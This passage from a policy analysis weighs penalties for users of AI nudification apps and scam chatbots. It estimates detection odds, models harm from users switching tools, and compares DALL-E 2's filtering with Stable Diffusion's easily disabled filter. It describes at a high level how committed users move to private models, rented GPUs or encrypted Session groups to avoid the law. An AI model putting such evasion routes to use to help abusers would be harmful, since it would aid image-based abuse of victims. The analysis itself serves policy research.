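Many customers of AI misuse services leave records. Harlan, Jo and Crockett, in *Mapping the Burden*, cite a count of 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue for nudification apps found through searches of the Apple and Google app stores. An app store usually knows which account downloaded an app, so its customers are easier to identify than people who pay a website in cryptocurrency.

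The victim is often the best source of evidence. In the 2026 survey, perpetrators most often targeted current or former sexual partners, who can identify a likely culprit more easily than a celebrity can. But the victim has to learn of the image, decide to report it and persuade the police to act. Harlan and colleagues say that stigma, self-blame and bad experiences with the police stop many victims from coming forward, and Monash Lens reports that victims got little help even when they did.

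Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of victims find out, 30 percent of those report it, and police identify the culprit in a quarter of reported cases. The chance of being caught is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.5 percent, about 1,000 times the chance of arrest per purchase that the Northern Irish figures imply for buying sex. But if the user keeps the image private, the victim will almost never find out, and the chance of being caught falls almost to zero.

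Hosting a service abroad protects its users from the law less than it protects its sellers. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that 110 countries have no law on intimate image abuse. The English offence of requesting an image applies wherever the site is, although the police may need the host country's help to get the customer's name.

### How easily users could switch

Users can easily find another app. In the Reddit data from *It Takes a Forum*, 1,543 people mentioned a commercial nudification app and 419 posted links to more than one. When a Telegram bot stopped working, one user complained about losing unused credits and another posted a link to an alternative.

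Moving to a private model takes more work, but people can learn. In the 4chan thread that the same study followed, 75 percent of requests for resources were for tools to make images independently. Among the 172 users who posted fakes under a consistent name, 71 had started out in some other role, and 40 of those had first exchanged posts with people who teach newcomers. But the thread attracts people who want to learn, so it isn't evidence of how many ordinary app customers would bother to.

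Equipment limits what some users can run. Cui and colleagues say that a typical image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the Wan 2.1 video model needs 24, which many people don't have. None of these studies counts how many users own such cards. People can also rent computing power online, and the guides in the 4chan thread explain how, but the rental company then has a record of their account and payment.

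There is some direct evidence that the law leads some users to change platforms. Long-standing members of the 4chan thread mentioned American legislation as a reason to share images in groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app that asks for no identifying information. One wrote that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law". Of the 282,154 posts, 547 (about 0.2 percent) mentioned Session, but people who have moved to a private group may have little reason to post about it.

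A minor inconvenience can put off casual buyers, as seems to have happened when PayPal closed booters' accounts. The evidence therefore suggests that casual users would mostly give up or find another app, while committed ones could move somewhere the police can't see.

### Two illustrative cases

The net-effect formula shows how much this difference matters. The example below uses invented numbers, with each user causing 1 unit of harm before the control.

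Take 1,000 schoolchildren who use a phone app to make fake nudes of classmates. The government makes this an offence, and police officers explain it in schools. Suppose 40 percent stop, 10 percent move to another app that is just as harmful and the rest carry on. The change in harm is

$\Delta H = 1000\,[\,0.1(1 - 1) - 0.4 \times 1\,] = -400$

With four pupils stopping for every one who moves to the other app, the law would increase total harm only if that app were more than five times as harmful as the first.

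Now take 1,000 committed users of paid sites and forums who are able to run a private model. Suppose 5 percent stop and 50 percent move to a private model. If they cause one and a half times as much harm there, because they make more images, then

$\Delta H = 1000\,[\,0.5(1.5 - 1) - 0.05 \times 1\,] = +200$

If users who switch to a private model cause only 0.8 times as much harm as before, because they share fewer outputs, total harm falls by 150. In this example, the law becomes counterproductive if they cause more than 1.1 times as much, so the private model need only be slightly more harmful than the old service.

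Whether it is more harmful depends on how much harm an image does if nobody else sees it. Suppose a committed user used to make ten images a month and share them all, and now makes 100 at home and shares five. Each shared image causes 0.1 units of harm, and each private one causes a fraction $x$ of that. The harm is now $0.1(5 + 95x)$, which reaches 1.1 when $x$ is about 0.06, so the law backfires if a private image does more than about 6 percent as much harm as a shared one.

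Neither number matters much for a user who already runs a private model. Such a user has no more private option to move to and little reason to stop, so the law would probably change nothing for them unless someone found the images.

A real law would affect both groups at once. With these numbers, and assuming the private model is one and a half times as harmful, total harm rises only if the committed users caused more than two-thirds of it before the law. Even a small minority could cause that much, because one person with a model can make thousands of images.

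Researchers have used surveys and website traffic to estimate roughly how many people use these tools. They have not measured what share stop or switch to something else after a penalty on AI users, or how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. The warning trials on decoy pornography sites come closest to measuring the share who stop, but they didn't track what the men did after leaving.

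### Fraud and hacking

Someone who buys a chatbot to write scam messages already risks prison for the scam. Suppose a scammer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a three-year sentence, or an average of about 1.1 days in prison a year. Adding a three-month sentence for buying the chatbot would raise that average by only 8 percent. If police seized the seller's customer list and used it to catch scammers, raising the chance of the three-year sentence to one in 100, the average would rise tenfold to about 11 days.

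A seller's customer list therefore matters much more than the new offence. Police already have a reason to seize it, and it may identify people who haven't yet committed a fraud. The best argument for a buying offence is that it would let police act against those people before anyone lost money. The argument that an offence changes norms is weaker here than for fake nudes because scammers already know that fraud is wrong.

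A ban on buying unrestricted models could also affect people who test AI systems for a living. Mink and colleagues interviewed one such tester, who works for a security provider and finds ways around AI companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix them. This person had also made sexual images of celebrities, so working as a tester doesn't rule out misuse.

Some users of sexual-image tools also commit fraud or extortion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes blackmailers who make fake intimate images and threaten to release them unless the victim pays. A penalty for making the image adds little to the punishment for extortion, although making the image may be easier to prove than extortion if the blackmailer hasn't yet asked for money.

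### What researchers propose instead

Most proposals combine user penalties with controls on suppliers. *It Takes a Forum* recommends making people liable for requesting images, teaching others to make them and developing the tools, as well as for publishing them. It also warns that rules can be too broad, citing online age checks. Harlan and colleagues see a loophole in the lack of a US federal offence of creating these images, but their main recommendations aim to make it easier for victims to get images removed.

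A creation offence also has to define who the creator is. Ding and colleagues point out that several American states punish creating such images without defining which people or companies in the AI supply chain count as creators. An unclear law might miss the user it was meant to deter, or punish a developer who did not know what a customer was making.

Flynn and colleagues want governments to go beyond criminal law and regulate how deepfake tools are made available, searched for and advertised. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) put more responsibility on the companies that develop and distribute models. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and filtered requests, and the researchers found no evidence that people used it to make fake nudes of individuals on a large scale. Stability AI let anyone download Stable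 Diffusion, with a filter that users could easily switch off, and it became a standard tool for making such images.

This comparison supports controls on developers, but less strongly than it seems to. People who wanted fake nudes had little reason to struggle with DALL-E 2 once they could download Stable Diffusion, so DALL-E 2's clean record may partly be due to people using the easier tool instead. Developers also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so better safeguards would mainly affect new models, while a penalty on users also applies to misuse of old ones.

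### The costs of punishing users

A penalty could do the most harm to the users it seems most likely to deter. If police recorded offences by 3 percent of the 1,000 schoolchildren in the illustration, 30 children would have a criminal record or something close to it, a harm the formula leaves out. A police warning or school discipline might deter nearly as many children with less harm, since Nagin's review suggests that being caught matters more than the size of the punishment. Nobody has tested this with nudification tools.

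Public opinion doesn't clearly favour one heavy penalty for everyone. In Umbach and Henry's survey about sharing intimate images without consent, the vast majority wanted some consequence, and women were more likely than men to want a harsh one. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) found that people judge AI-made images differently depending on who the target is and how the creator uses the images.

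Catching people who use private models would mean searching more devices or monitoring what people do on their own computers. Mink and colleagues report that privacy is a major reason some people, including those with stigmatised sexual interests, make lawful sexual content at home. They also warn that broad censorship could push creators of lawful content towards places like 4chan, where they would meet people who make abusive images. A control that did this would bring new users into the market for abusive images.

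Penalties may also discourage people from seeking help. Safe Online (2026), a fund that supports research on protecting children online, notes that studies of warnings have mostly measured whether people immediately stop searching, and much less whether they get professional help. The concern about discouraging help-seeking is probably weaker for nudification tools than for CSAM. The perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed played down the harm, and people who see nothing wrong with their behavior are unlikely to seek help anyway.

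A pupil who regrets making an image may keep quiet if telling a teacher could lead to a criminal record. Friends may also keep quiet to avoid getting a classmate into serious trouble. A harsher penalty could therefore make detection less likely, because friends are often the only witnesses in a school.
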